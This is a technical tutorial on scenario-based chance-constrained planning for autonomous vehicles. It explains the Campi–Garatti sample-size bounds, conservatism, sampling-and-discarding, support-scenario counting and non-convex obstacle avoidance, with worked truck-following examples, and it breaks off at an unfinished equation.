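# Scenario-based chance-constrained planning for autonomous vehicles: guarantees and conservatism

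## The planning problem: avoiding obstacles whose motion is uncertain

Scenario-based chance-constrained planning chooses the motion of an autonomous vehicle or robot among road users whose next moves it cannot know. The planner samples many possible futures from a traffic prediction model, then searches for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision in all of them. Scenario theory, a branch of optimisation mathematics from the 2000s, relates the number of sampled futures to the probability that the manoeuvre still ends in a collision. Many of the method's difficulties come from the planning problem itself, so related planners share them.

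### How a planner works

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose motion the planner computes, and an obstacle is anything it must not hit, such as a truck or a pedestrian. Planners of this kind treat driving as an optimisation problem over a short period into the future, called the horizon. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives the general form of the problem, which is to minimise a cost subject to constraints on how the ego vehicle can move, what its actuators can deliver and which places it must avoid.

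A vehicle model describes how the vehicle can move. Its equations take the current state and commands and return the state one time step later. *MMD-OPT* (Sharma and Singh, 2024) uses a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. The state consists of the distance along the road, the sideways offset from a reference line, the heading and the speed; the commands are acceleration and steering angle. The cost adds up squared departures from a desired speed and lane position, with penalties for hard acceleration and sharp steering. Every plan must stay within the lane edges and the limits on speed and acceleration. On an empty road, minimising such a cost produces ordinary driving along the lane.

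Other road users make the problem hard because the planner has to rely on a model to predict where they will be. Some prediction models are very simple. de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, simulate pedestrians who keep a constant velocity apart from a random Gaussian disturbance at every step. Others are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Ahn, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Motion Planning against Multimodal Distributions based on a Scenario Approach*, describe a network that takes in each vehicle's recent motion and the layout of the road, and can then generate as many possible trajectories as the planner needs. Near a junction these trajectories fall into separate groups, one for turning and another for going straight. A prediction with several separate likely outcomes is called multimodal.

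Predictions quickly become outdated, so the planner replans many times a second, an approach called model predictive control. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) describes a loop in which the controller solves the problem over a short horizon, applies only the first input, measures the state again and repeats. The planner of de Groot and colleagues looks 4 seconds ahead in 20 steps of 0.2 seconds and computes a new plan every 50 milliseconds, so the robot drives about one eightieth of each plan before the next one replaces it.

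A planner's risk can therefore be assessed in two ways. An open-loop assessment estimates how likely a single plan is to end in a collision if the vehicle follows it to the end. A closed-loop assessment estimates the risk of the behaviour that results from repeated replanning. The two can differ considerably in either direction. A plan with a 5% collision risk over 4 seconds may never lead to a collision, because the next plan can still brake if a pedestrian steps out. On the other hand, a ten-minute drive at 20 plans a second involves 12,000 plans, which creates many chances for a collision even if the risk per plan is small.

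### Three ways to treat an uncertain prediction

The simplest policy is to plan as if one predicted trajectory, usually the average or the most likely, were certain. This works while the predictions stay close together. But if an oncoming car is equally likely to turn left or right, the average trajectory runs straight ahead, where the car will not go. A planner that avoids only the average may then steer into one of the paths the car could take. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-way intersection without signals, where a planner that treated the predicted trajectories as known collided in 36% of trials.

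Robust planning, at the other extreme, requires a plan that avoids a collision in every possible outcome. Such a plan is as safe as possible, but often none exists. A Gaussian distribution is unbounded, so there is always some tiny probability that a pedestrian ends up where the robot is, whatever the plan. Planners can truncate the distribution and avoid only the region that the obstacle could physically reach, but Xu and colleagues point out that every manoeuvre the other driver might make then counts equally, however unlikely, and the vehicle may freeze. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) gives a small geometrical example in which a path has to cross a rectangle past two square obstacles whose positions are uncertain. For any path, some placement of the squares blocks it, so the robust problem has no solution.

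Even where a robust solution exists, it can be very conservative. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gives a deliberately extreme example. The problem is to minimize x subject to x ≥ 0, but with probability one in a million the constraint becomes x ≥ 1,000,000. The robust solution is x = 1,000,000, while x = 0 is allowed if the acceptable risk is slightly larger than one in a million. If the rare event happens, x = 0 falls short of the constraint by 1,000,000.

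The third policy is to accept a small, stated probability of failure, expressed as a chance constraint. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes this as a compromise for cases where satisfying the constraint in all circumstances would be too costly or impossible. The constraint bounds a probability computed from a model, which is not the same as the collision rate in traffic. In the intersection simulation of Xu and colleagues, a chance-constrained planner collided in 10% of trials, which is far better than 36% but still a great many collisions. Xu and colleagues argue that such planners often find no permissible plan once the predictions spread out, because the clearance they require can exceed the width of the road.

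### The chance-constrained problem

In symbols, with a horizon of T steps, the planner has to solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\quad & J(x,u)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\quad \text{for } t=0,\dots,T-1,\\
& \Pr\bigl(\lVert p_t-\delta_{t,o}\rVert \ge r \ \text{ for every step } t \text{ and every obstacle } o\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the ego vehicle at step t, $u_t$ the command, f the vehicle model and J the cost. The vehicle's position is $p_t$, and $\delta_{t,o}$ is the random position of obstacle o. If the vehicle and obstacle are modelled as discs, r is the sum of their radii; de Groot and colleagues cover the ego vehicle with several discs and apply the same condition to each. The plan must also respect lane edges and actuator limits. The planner looks for the drivable plan with the lowest cost for which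 the probability of avoiding every obstacle at every step is at least 1 − ε. The risk level ε is the largest collision probability that the planner may accept. Experiments commonly use 0.05 for a single plan, which would be alarmingly high for a whole journey.

Pr refers to the distribution that the prediction model supplies, because nobody knows the true distribution of what pedestrians and drivers will do. De Groot and colleagues state that with an estimated distribution, the guarantee relates to that estimate. Ahn and colleagues assume that their forecasting network is accurate and leave the case where it is inaccurate to future work.

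The constraint above limits joint risk, the chance of any collision over the whole plan. Many planners instead limit marginal risk, which they count separately for each time step or each obstacle. Suppose each of 20 steps carries a 5% risk. If the same futures cause the collision at every step, the joint risk is also 5%. If collisions at different steps were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The actual joint risk depends on how strongly an obstacle's position at one moment determines its position at the next. In a simulation with four pedestrians, de Groot and colleagues held a comparison planner to 5% for each step and each pedestrian, and the joint risk of its plans reached 12.7%. A planner can restore the joint guarantee by using Boole's inequality to divide the 5% among the steps and obstacles, but the result is usually too cautious.

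Readers have to check what "joint" covers in each paper. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes a bound at every time step as the common formulation in motion planning. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) uses a constraint that is joint across all obstacles but applies to each time step separately. Two planners with the same ε of 0.05 may therefore provide quite different guarantees.

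### Why the probability is hard to compute

The problem is easy for a single obstacle at a single step if its position has a Gaussian distribution and a straight boundary replaces the disc around it. With all of these simplifications, the chance constraint becomes an ordinary safety margin that keeps the vehicle a certain number of standard deviations away from the obstacle's predicted mean position. This reduction depends on each simplification.

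The Gaussian assumption is the first to fail. The safety margin comes from a quantile, the distance that the obstacle exceeds with a probability of exactly ε. Ahn and colleagues note that a mixture of just two Gaussians, the simplest model of an obstacle that either turns or goes straight, has no closed formula for its quantile, and that an existing search method for such mixtures is too slow for real-time use. Sharma and Singh observe that the formula for a neural predictor's distribution may be intractable or unknown, so a planner often has only samples to work with.

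With four pedestrians, 20 steps and two coordinates for each position, the probability of a collision anywhere along a planned trajectory is an integral over 160 dimensions. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) notes that such integrals can generally be evaluated only in low dimensions. Computing a probability can be hard even in much simpler problems. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result about a weighted sum of random numbers, each distributed uniformly over an interval. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can compute to high accuracy the probability that the sum stays below a fixed limit.

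Simulation can estimate the probability by sampling many futures and counting the collisions. De Groot and colleagues did this after their experiments, with 100,000 samples. A planner needs these estimates quickly and for many candidate plans, and a smaller ε requires more samples. According to De Groot and colleagues, earlier planners that estimate joint risk from samples take around 1,000 milliseconds per plan, while only 50 milliseconds are available.

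Even if the probability were easy to compute, one last difficulty would remain: a chance constraint can make the set of permissible plans non-convex. Optimisation is easy when this set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permissible plans contains only permissible plans. Suppose that two rare events each have a probability of 4% and that ε is 5%. A plan may ignore either event, but not both. One permissible plan prepares for the first event, another prepares for the second, and a plan halfway between them may be ready for neither. The permissible set can then split into separate pieces, and the best plan in one piece may be much worse than the best plan in another.

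### Sampling instead of computing

Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced chance constraints in *Chance-Constrained Programming* for planning over time under uncertainty, and illustrated them with an industrial example. Miller and Wagner studied joint chance constraints in 1965. Most chance-constrained problems remained computationally hard to solve, and the scenario approach was a response to that difficulty. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) credit the approach to Calafiore and Campi's 2005 paper with the one-in-a-million example and to *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006), by the same two researchers, which applied it to controller design.

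The scenario approach avoids computing the probability in the chance constraint by drawing N samples of the uncertain quantity and requiring the solution to satisfy the constraint for each one. For a vehicle, each sample is a scenario that gives the trajectories of all obstacles over the whole horizon. N ordinary constraints, one per scenario, replace the chance constraint. Obstacle positions are known in each, and the resulting deterministic optimisation is called the scenario program. Because each scenario contains every obstacle at every step, a plan that avoids all of them directly addresses the joint risk of hitting any obstacle at any step. The distribution can have any shape, and Nemirovski and Shapiro stress that one need not even know it as long as one can sample from it, as a neural predictor allows. For convex problems, Calafiore and Campi's theorem gives a number of samples that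 is enough to make the remaining risk small with high confidence. This is not certain because the samples drawn may be unrepresentative.

Critics have called the method both too cautious and not cautious enough, and the first complaint is the older one. Schildbach and colleagues objected in 2013 that earlier scenario-based controllers, in repeated operation, either were designed for full robustness or violated constraints much less often than allowed. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) calls such planners overly conservative, with planned risk much lower than the accepted bound unless someone tunes the number of samples by hand. De Groot and colleagues designed their planner to be less cautious than its rivals, but with four pedestrians and an allowed risk of 5%, the highest risk they measured was 1.13%.

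Sharma and Singh report the reverse. In their simulations with a multimodal moving obstacle, the classical scenario approach had significantly higher collision rates than their own planner. They gave it only as many sampled trajectories as their planner kept from a pool of 100, whereas de Groot and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,237 scenarios for a 5% risk level. The smaller sample probably explains some of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the two studies also used different prediction models, and one evaluated single plans while the other had a robot replan as it moved through a crowd.

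## The guarantee for convex problems and the number of samples it needs

Convex problems have a sharp bound on the number of scenarios a planner needs. A problem is convex here if its cost is convex and each sampled future, taken alone, permits a convex set of plans. Keeping a distance behind a truck meets this condition, but passing a pedestrian on either the left or the right does not, and such problems need the bounds in the next section.

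The set of plans that satisfy several convex constraints is itself convex, so the scenario program stays easy to solve even when the permissible set of the chance constraint is split into separate pieces. In the earlier example of two rare events with a probability of 4% each, the chance-constrained planner had to choose which event to ignore. A scenario planner instead accounts for every event in its sample, which usually includes both.

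### The recipe

The planner proceeds in three steps.

1. It fixes the risk level ε and a confidence parameter β, and computes the sample size N from these two and from d, the number of decision variables. Decision variables are the numbers that the optimiser is free to choose, such as one acceleration command for each time step.
2. It draws N independent scenarios from the prediction model and solves the scenario program, with one collision constraint for each scenario.
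3. The vehicle applies the plan or, in model predictive control, only the plan's first command.

The resulting guarantee concerns the violation probability V(x), which is the probability that a new scenario from the same distribution breaks the constraint under plan x. Garatti and Campi, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, interpret V(x) as the long-run fraction of independent futures in which the same plan would fail.

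The plan depends on the scenarios drawn, so V varies from one draw to the next. An unlucky draw may contain only harmless futures, and the plan is then too bold. No finite sample can rule this out. The confidence parameter β limits how often it happens:

$$
\Pr\nolimits^{N}\bigl(V(x^*)>\varepsilon\bigr)\le\beta ,
$$

where x* is the solution of the scenario program and Prᴺ refers to the random draw of all N scenarios. The risk level ε therefore concerns the next future, which the vehicle has yet to meet, while β concerns the N samples already in the planner's memory.

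With β = 0.01, up to one plan in a hundred may carry more risk than ε. In a ten-minute drive with 12,000 plans, the expected number of such plans could be as high as 120. With β = 10⁻⁶, it is at most 0.012. Researchers therefore usually choose a β small enough to neglect, which requires fairly few additional samples.

### A car behind a truck

Consider a car that has to choose a single number, the position x to which it will advance behind a truck. A sensor or a forecast leaves the position X of the truck's rear uncertain, and the car must keep a gap g. It wants to get as far forward as possible, so the scenario program is

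$$
\max_x\; x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le X_i-g\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N .
$$

The solution is the smallest sampled position minus the gap, x* = min Xᵢ − g. The plan fails if the truck's rear is farther back than in every sample.

Suppose that X has a continuous distribution. The risk of the plan exceeds ε only if none of the N samples landed in the rearmost part of the distribution that has probability ε. Each sample misses that part with probability 1 − ε, and the samples are independent, so

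$$
\Pr\nolimits^{N}(V>\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^N .
$$

This formula is exact. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the smallest sufficient N is 90, because 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099 and 0.95⁸⁹ ≈ 0.0104.

The truck's actual position and the 90 samples are 91 independent draws from the same distribution. The plan fails if the actual position is the rearmost of the 91, and each draw is equally likely to be rearmost. The mean risk is therefore 1/91, or 1.1%, about a fifth of the allowed 5%. The mean has to be this low because the risk varies a lot from one set of 90 samples to another, and it must stay within 5% for 99% of those sets.

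This caution leaves road space unused. Let X be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the car knew the distribution exactly, it could plan for the 5% quantile, which lies 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.29 m, behind the truck's mean position. The smallest of 90 Gaussian samples lies on average 2.47 standard deviations, or 4.94 m, behind the mean. On average, the scenario planner therefore keeps the car about 1.65 m farther back than the chance constraint requires. The stopping point also changes with each new draw, with a spread of almost 0.9 m around its average.

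The planner can obtain the guarantee without knowing the distribution of X, because the risk depends only on the order of the samples, and the next draw has the same probability of being the rearmost under any continuous distribution. The average distance lost does depend on the distribution, and it is larger when extreme values are common. If X follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a Gaussian, with the same standard deviation of 2 m, the mean risk is still 1/91, but the average loss grows to nearly 3 m.

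### Support scenarios

In the truck example, the plan changes only if the planner deletes the rearmost sample, in which case the car moves forward. A sampled scenario whose removal would change the plan is called a support scenario, or a support constraint.

A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support scenarios, however many scenarios the planner draws. The permissible sets of the individual scenarios and the set of plans with a lower objective value than x* have no point in common, since otherwise x* would not be optimal. Helly's theorem states that if a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 or fewer of them already have none. This smaller group must include the set of better plans, because the scenarios' permissible sets all contain x*. The group therefore includes at most d scenarios, which are enough to rule out any better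 plan. If the optimal plan is unique, the planner can delete any other scenario without changing the plan.

The number of support scenarios can be lower than d. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gives the example of finding the smallest circle that contains a set of points in the plane. Here d = 3, because the optimiser chooses two coordinates for the centre and one radius. Sometimes three points on the rim determine the circle, but if two points lie far apart and the rest cluster between them, those two are enough. A problem is fully supported if it has exactly d support scenarios with probability one. The truck example is fully supported, with d = 1. The paper's example of finding the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains all the points is also fully supported, with d = 3.

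The number of support scenarios limits the risk because of the same symmetry as before. Suppose the planner has solved the problem with N scenarios and a new one is drawn. If the new scenario breaks the plan, including it would change the plan, so it is a support scenario of the problem with N + 1 scenarios. If it does not break the plan, including it changes nothing. The plan therefore fails exactly when the new scenario is a support scenario among the N + 1 interchangeable draws. At most d of the draws are support scenarios, so the mean risk is at most d/(N + 1). For a fully supported problem it is exactly d/(N + 1), which gives 1/91 again for the truck example.

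This argument uses independence and convexity but no property of the distribution, so recorded events can also serve as samples, without any model. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, point out that the uncertain quantity may be very complex, such as the electrical trace of a patient's heart in one medical application. The uncertainty affects the decision only through the constraints it imposes.

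### The exact bound

A mean is not enough for a guarantee with confidence 1 − β. Calafiore and Campi had already bounded the chance of an unlucky draw, and in 2008 Campi and Garatti proved the best possible version for convex problems:

$$
\Pr\nolimits^{N}\bigl(V(x^*)>\varepsilon\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.
$$

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N independent trials succeed when each succeeds with probability ε. For d = 1, only the i = 0 term remains, and the bound becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ, as for the truck. For fully supported problems the inequality is an equality, so improving the bound requires further assumptions about the problem.

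The proof for the fully supported case is short. Draw m scenarios, where m is at least d. Exactly one group of d scenarios supports the plan, and there are $\binom{m}{d}$ possible groups, all equally likely. Consider the plan that one such group would produce by itself, and let v be its risk. The group supports the full problem if this plan also satisfies the other m − d scenarios, which happens with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Because some group must support the plan, the probabilities add up to one:

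$$
\binom{m}{d}\int_0^1(1-v)^{m-d}\,dF(v)=1\qquad\text{for every } m\ge d .
$$

Here F is the distribution of the risk of a plan made from only d scenarios. The function F(v) = vᵈ is the only one that satisfies all of these equations, whatever the problem. For the truck it means that a plan based on a single sample has a risk spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so it fails half the time on average. With N scenarios, the probability of a risk above ε is the same integral taken from ε to 1:

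$$
\binom{N}{d}\int_\varepsilon^1(1-v)^{N-d}\,d\,v^{d-1}\,dv ,
$$

and repeated integration by parts turns it into the binomial sum. The risk then follows a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, whose mean is d/(N + 1). For problems with fewer support scenarios, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution from a point to a ball that touches d constraints, and show that the ball's risk obeys the same formula. The plan at its centre cannot be riskier than the ball, so the sum remains a valid upper limit.

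The new bound is much tighter than the 2006 bound of Calafiore and Campi. In the strip example, with 1,650 points, three variables and ε = 0.01, it limits the probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution to about 10⁻⁵. The 2006 bound gives 48.4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For ten variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, the new bound reduces the required number of scenarios from 1,344 to 581.

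### How the sample size grows

A computer can find the smallest N that brings the binomial sum below β, but a simple formula is often enough. A standard estimate for binomial tails, the Chernoff bound, shows that the sum is at most

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\varepsilon N-d+1)^2}{2\varepsilon N}\right)
$$

whenever εN is at least d − 1. Setting this to β and simplifying gives a sufficient size:

$$
N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d+\ln\frac1\beta\right).
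$$

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses this form for a controller that works from measured data instead of a model. This form overestimates the number of scenarios needed, especially in small problems. For the truck, it gives 225 scenarios when 90 are enough.

The next table is for a planner with 20 decision variables, for example one acceleration for each of 20 time steps, and β = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β, rounded to three digits.

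| Risk level ε | N from the simple formula | Smallest N from the binomial sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,353 | 962 |
| 0.01 | 6,764 | 4,870 |
| 0.001 | 67,632 | 48,800 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 676,311 | 488,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6,763,103 | 4.88 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 67,631,022 | 48.8 million |

The sample size is inversely proportional to ε, so reducing the risk tenfold requires ten times as many scenarios. For a risk of one in a million, the simple formula gives 68 million scenarios. If each scenario contains four pedestrians at 20 time steps, the planner has to handle more than five billion sampled positions in a fraction of a second. Partly for this reason, experiments commonly use risk levels near 0.05.

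Higher confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² at ε = 0.05 raises N from 1,353 to 1,906, a 41% increase for a chance of failure a million times smaller. N grows proportionally more when d is small. For the truck, lowering β from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ raises N from 90 to 270. The extra samples take little computing time, but they reduce the mean risk to 0.37% and make the car give up about 2.4 m of road beyond the 5% quantile instead of 1.65 m.

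More decision variables bring the mean risk closer to the limit. With d = 20 and N = 962, a fully supported problem has a mean risk of 20/963, or 2.1%, about two fifths of the allowed 5%. For the truck planner with β = 10⁻⁶, the mean risk is less than a tenth of the limit. A larger d raises the typical risk relative to its random fluctuation, so the planner needs less margin for unlucky samples.

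### Drawing more scenarios and discarding some

The truck planner loses distance because its plan depends on the single most extreme scenario it sampled. Drawing more scenarios without discarding any makes this worse, since the extreme moves farther out. In scenario removal, also known as sampling and discarding, the planner draws a larger sample, discards the k most restrictive scenarios and satisfies the rest.

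With k = 10, the car ignores the ten rearmost sampled positions and stops behind the eleventh. Its risk exceeds ε only if at most ten samples landed in the rearmost 5% of the distribution, so the condition on N is

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{N}{i}0.05^i\,0.95^{N-i}\le 0.01 .
$$

The smallest solution is N = 398. By the symmetry argument, the mean risk is now 11/399, or 2.8%. The next table compares three choices, each with at most a 1% probability of exceeding the 5% risk level.

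| Discarded scenarios k | Sample size N | Mean risk | Average distance lost beyond the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1.1% | 1.65 m |
| 10 | 398 | 2.8% | 0.57 m |
| 100 | about 2,500 | 4.0% | 0.2 m |

A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the 5% quantile, so the planner needs a smaller margin for error. As N grows, the theory allows the discarded share k/N to approach ε, and the plan then approaches the true chance-constrained optimum of this example.

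Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, extended the guarantee to every convex problem. If the planner draws N scenarios and discards k of them, the probability that the plan's risk exceeds ε is at most

$$
\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.
$$

The planner may use any rule to choose which scenarios to discard, including a greedy one that repeatedly removes whichever scenario improves the cost most. The only requirement is that the final plan violates every discarded scenario. This rules out discarding irrelevant scenarios, which would not lower the cost.

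The factor in front of the sum is needed because the choice is made after seeing the sample. In the truck example, the only way to violate exactly ten samples is to stop between the tenth and the eleventh, so the factor is 1 and the formula is exact. A fully supported problem with 20 variables has $\binom{29}{10}$, or about 20 million, different plans that each violate exactly ten scenarios and are optimal for the rest. The guarantee has to hold even if the removal rule picks the riskiest of them. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, discarding ten scenarios raises the required number of samples from 962 to about 1,780. Without the factor, about 1,250 would be enough, so the factor accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase. No equally general theorem could go below 1,250, because Campi and Garatti prove that for the least favourable problem and removal rule, the chance of excessive risk is at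 least the sum on its own.

They also fitted a strip around a cubic curve to 2,000 random points, a problem with five variables. A strip containing all the points was 6.08 units wide, with a risk of at most 1.7%. Greedily removing 90 points reduced the width to 2.06 but raised the limit on the risk to 9.7%. The user can compute the width and risk limit for many values of k and then pick the preferred compromise, provided that the confidence parameters for all those values are added together. Here β was 10⁻¹⁰ for each value, so the total for ten values is 10⁻⁹.

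How the planner selects scenarios affects the bound. Cannon (2017) proposes a randomised selection and derives tighter confidence bounds for it than those for optimal or greedy discarding. The same bounds apply if the planner first solves a sampled problem and then counts how often its plan fails on additional samples. Cannon uses this result to design a procedure that repeats the two stages until a plan meets the required tolerance.

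### Reading the risk from the solution

The bound is also conservative because it uses d, the largest number of support scenarios a problem could have, and the actual number can be much smaller. Discarding scenarios does not help with this.

The car now chooses 20 positions, one for each time step, and must keep the gap at every step. The constraints are still linear, and d = 20. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the planner draws 962 trajectories of the truck. Suppose first that the only uncertainty is how hard the truck brakes. The sampled trajectories never cross, and the one with the hardest braking is the rearmost at every step, so it is the only support scenario for all 20 decisions. The plan fails only if the truck brakes harder than in every sample, so the mean risk is 1/963, or about 0.1%, which is about one fiftieth of the 5% limit.

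At the opposite extreme, the truck's position varies independently at each step. A different trajectory is then usually the rearmost at each step, so there are about 20 support scenarios, and the mean risk is 2.1%. The sample size, the number of variables and the guarantee are the same in both cases, but the actual risk differs by a factor of 20. Real vehicles move continuously, so their positions at neighbouring moments are closely linked, and a planner behind a truck is probably closer to the first case.

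A planner can find out which case it faces by solving the problem and counting the support scenarios. Campi and Garatti (2018), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, prove that it may then base its risk estimate on this count. If it finds k support scenarios, the limit is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

$$
\frac{\beta}{N+1}\sum_{m=k}^{N}\binom{m}{k}t^{\,m-k}=\binom{N}{k}t^{\,N-k}.
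$$

V is at most ε(k) with confidence 1 − β. For the braking truck, one support scenario among 962 gives a limit of 2.0% instead of 5%. If such a result is expected, planning can start with 386 scenarios, which are enough to certify 5% if only one of them supports the plan. With 20 support scenarios among 962, the limit is 5.7%, slightly worse than the 5% available in advance. No method can improve the limit for every possible number of support scenarios, because the earlier bound is already exact for fully supported problems.

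Their main example is the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, a problem with 101 variables. The fixed bound limits the risk to 15.17% with β = 10⁻⁶. The solution had 28 points on the sphere's surface, which lowered the limit to 6.71%. The true risk was 3.67%. Over 500 repetitions, the true risk averaged 0.44 times the limit, so the limit was still conservative. Most of this conservatism was unavoidable, because even for a problem known in advance to have exactly 28 support scenarios, the best possible limit would be 5.97%.

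Garatti and Campi later added a lower limit on the risk, so the number of support scenarios gives an interval for it. One of their tests has the same form as the car with many positions. The program shifts 400 coordinates just far enough to cover 1,000 random points, and they solved it 100,000 times for each of two distributions. The number of support scenarios and the risk behaved very differently under the two distributions, but both sets of results concentrated in the region the theory predicts.

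Counting the support scenarios takes extra computation because the planner has to remove the active constraints one at a time and check whether the plan changes. This is practical in convex problems, but *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* describes the count as requiring too much computation in general and the resulting limit as still conservative. Its method, for planners that repeatedly solve similar problems, measures the risk of each past plan, fits a Beta distribution with an effective number of support scenarios in place of d, and adjusts N accordingly.

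The confidence 1 − β covers the whole procedure of drawing scenarios, solving, counting the support scenarios and stating a risk limit. It does not apply separately to the draws that give a particular count, such as one. Garatti and Campi show this with a two-variable problem that has common constraints and rare ones, which occur with probability q. The solution has a single support scenario only if at least N − 1 of the N samples are rare. The plan then ignores nearly all the common constraints, so its risk is at least 1 − q. With q = 0.1 and N = 20, a planner that sees one support scenario has a plan that fails at least 90% of the time. Such a draw has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it hardly affects β. They prove that nobody can state a useful confidence for the particular count observed without some prior assumption about the problem.

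### Limits of the guarantee

V is the probability that the plan fails, regardless of how severe the failure is. A truck that stops 5 cm inside the planned gap counts the same as one that stops 20 m short of its expected position. Suppose the truck makes an emergency stop in one future out of 200. With 90 samples, the chance that none includes such a stop is 0.995⁹⁰, or 64%. In those cases the car plans as though the emergency stop could not happen. Its risk may still be well within the 5% limit, even though this rare failure would be the worst collision. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* treats the degree of violation as a separate quantity and derives an upper bound for it. No finite bound exists if the truck's position is Gaussian, because a Gaussian allows any distance, however improbable.

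The theorem also requires independent samples. If a predictor returns 90 trajectories, but only nine are distinct and each appears ten times, the planner will calculate a 1% chance of exceeding a 5% risk. The correct chance is 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the mean risk is 10%. Successive frames of a traffic recording can cause a milder form of this problem because they show nearly the same situation.

The controller of Zieglmeier and colleagues shows how easily the condition can fail. It stores its past prediction errors and builds each scenario by drawing from them at random, independently for every time step. Given the stored errors, the scenarios are independent, and the theorem applies to the distribution they are drawn from. But if actual errors persist from one time step to the next, that distribution differs from the one the controller will encounter, as it does whenever a prediction model is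 wrong.

Choosing among plans after drawing the scenarios can also break the guarantee. For example, a planner might draw ten separate sets of 90 scenarios, solve all ten problems and follow the plan that lets the car advance farthest. The chance that this plan's risk exceeds 5% is 9.5% instead of 1%, because one unlucky set out of ten is enough. The same problem arises when a planner redraws its scenarios whenever the first set gives an unsatisfactory plan.

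If no plan satisfies all N constraints, the scenario program has no solution, and the theorem doesn't help choose what the vehicle should do. Campi and Garatti's extended version of the theorem bounds the probability that a solution exists and is too risky. In the truck example, a solution always exists because the car can stop farther back, but there may be none if another vehicle is close behind the car.

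## What changes when obstacles make the problem non-convex

A pedestrian standing in the middle of a path makes the set of allowed plans non-convex, even if the planner knows exactly where the pedestrian will be. The robot can pass on the left or on the right, but a plan halfway between those two runs into the pedestrian.

In a convex problem, the number of support scenarios is at most d, the number of decision variables. Without convexity, this bound can fail. Suppose a robot has to get through a wall with six doorways or take a longer way round. In each of six sampled futures, a pedestrian blocks a different doorway, so the robot takes the detour. If the planner deletes any one scenario, the doorway blocked in it becomes free and the robot uses it. All six are therefore support scenarios, and a wall with sixty doorways could have sixty, however few variables describe the path. *A general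 scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) illustrates a similar case with six constraints, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of support scenarios has no upper limit.

Support scenarios are also harder to find. In a convex problem they are among the active constraints, which the plan only just satisfies. The robot on its detour is nowhere near the doorways, so none of the six constraints is active, yet each affects the plan. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues point out in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) that, to find them, a planner may have to remove scenarios one by one and solve the non-convex problem again each time.

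### Choosing a side with binary variables

One remedy is to make the choice of side an explicit variable. Let y be the robot's sideways position as it passes a pedestrian, δᵢ the pedestrian's sideways position in scenario i, and r the sum of their radii. A binary variable z takes the value 0 or 1, and M is a number larger than any distance on the road. The constraints are

$$
y\ge\delta_i+r-Mz,\qquad y\le\delta_i-r+M(1-z)\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N .
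$$

If z = 0, the robot must pass on the side where y is larger, and M makes the second constraint so loose that it has no effect. If z = 1, the second constraint applies and the first has no effect. This is the big-M method. The robot can stay clear of a box-shaped obstacle on any of four sides, and two binary variables per obstacle and time step are enough to choose one.

Once all the binary variables are fixed, the remaining problem is convex if the vehicle model is linear. With $n_b$ binary variables, the planner in effect solves $2^{n_b}$ convex problems with the same scenarios and follows the cheapest plan. Any of these plans might be the unlucky one, so Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, add up their probabilities:

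$$
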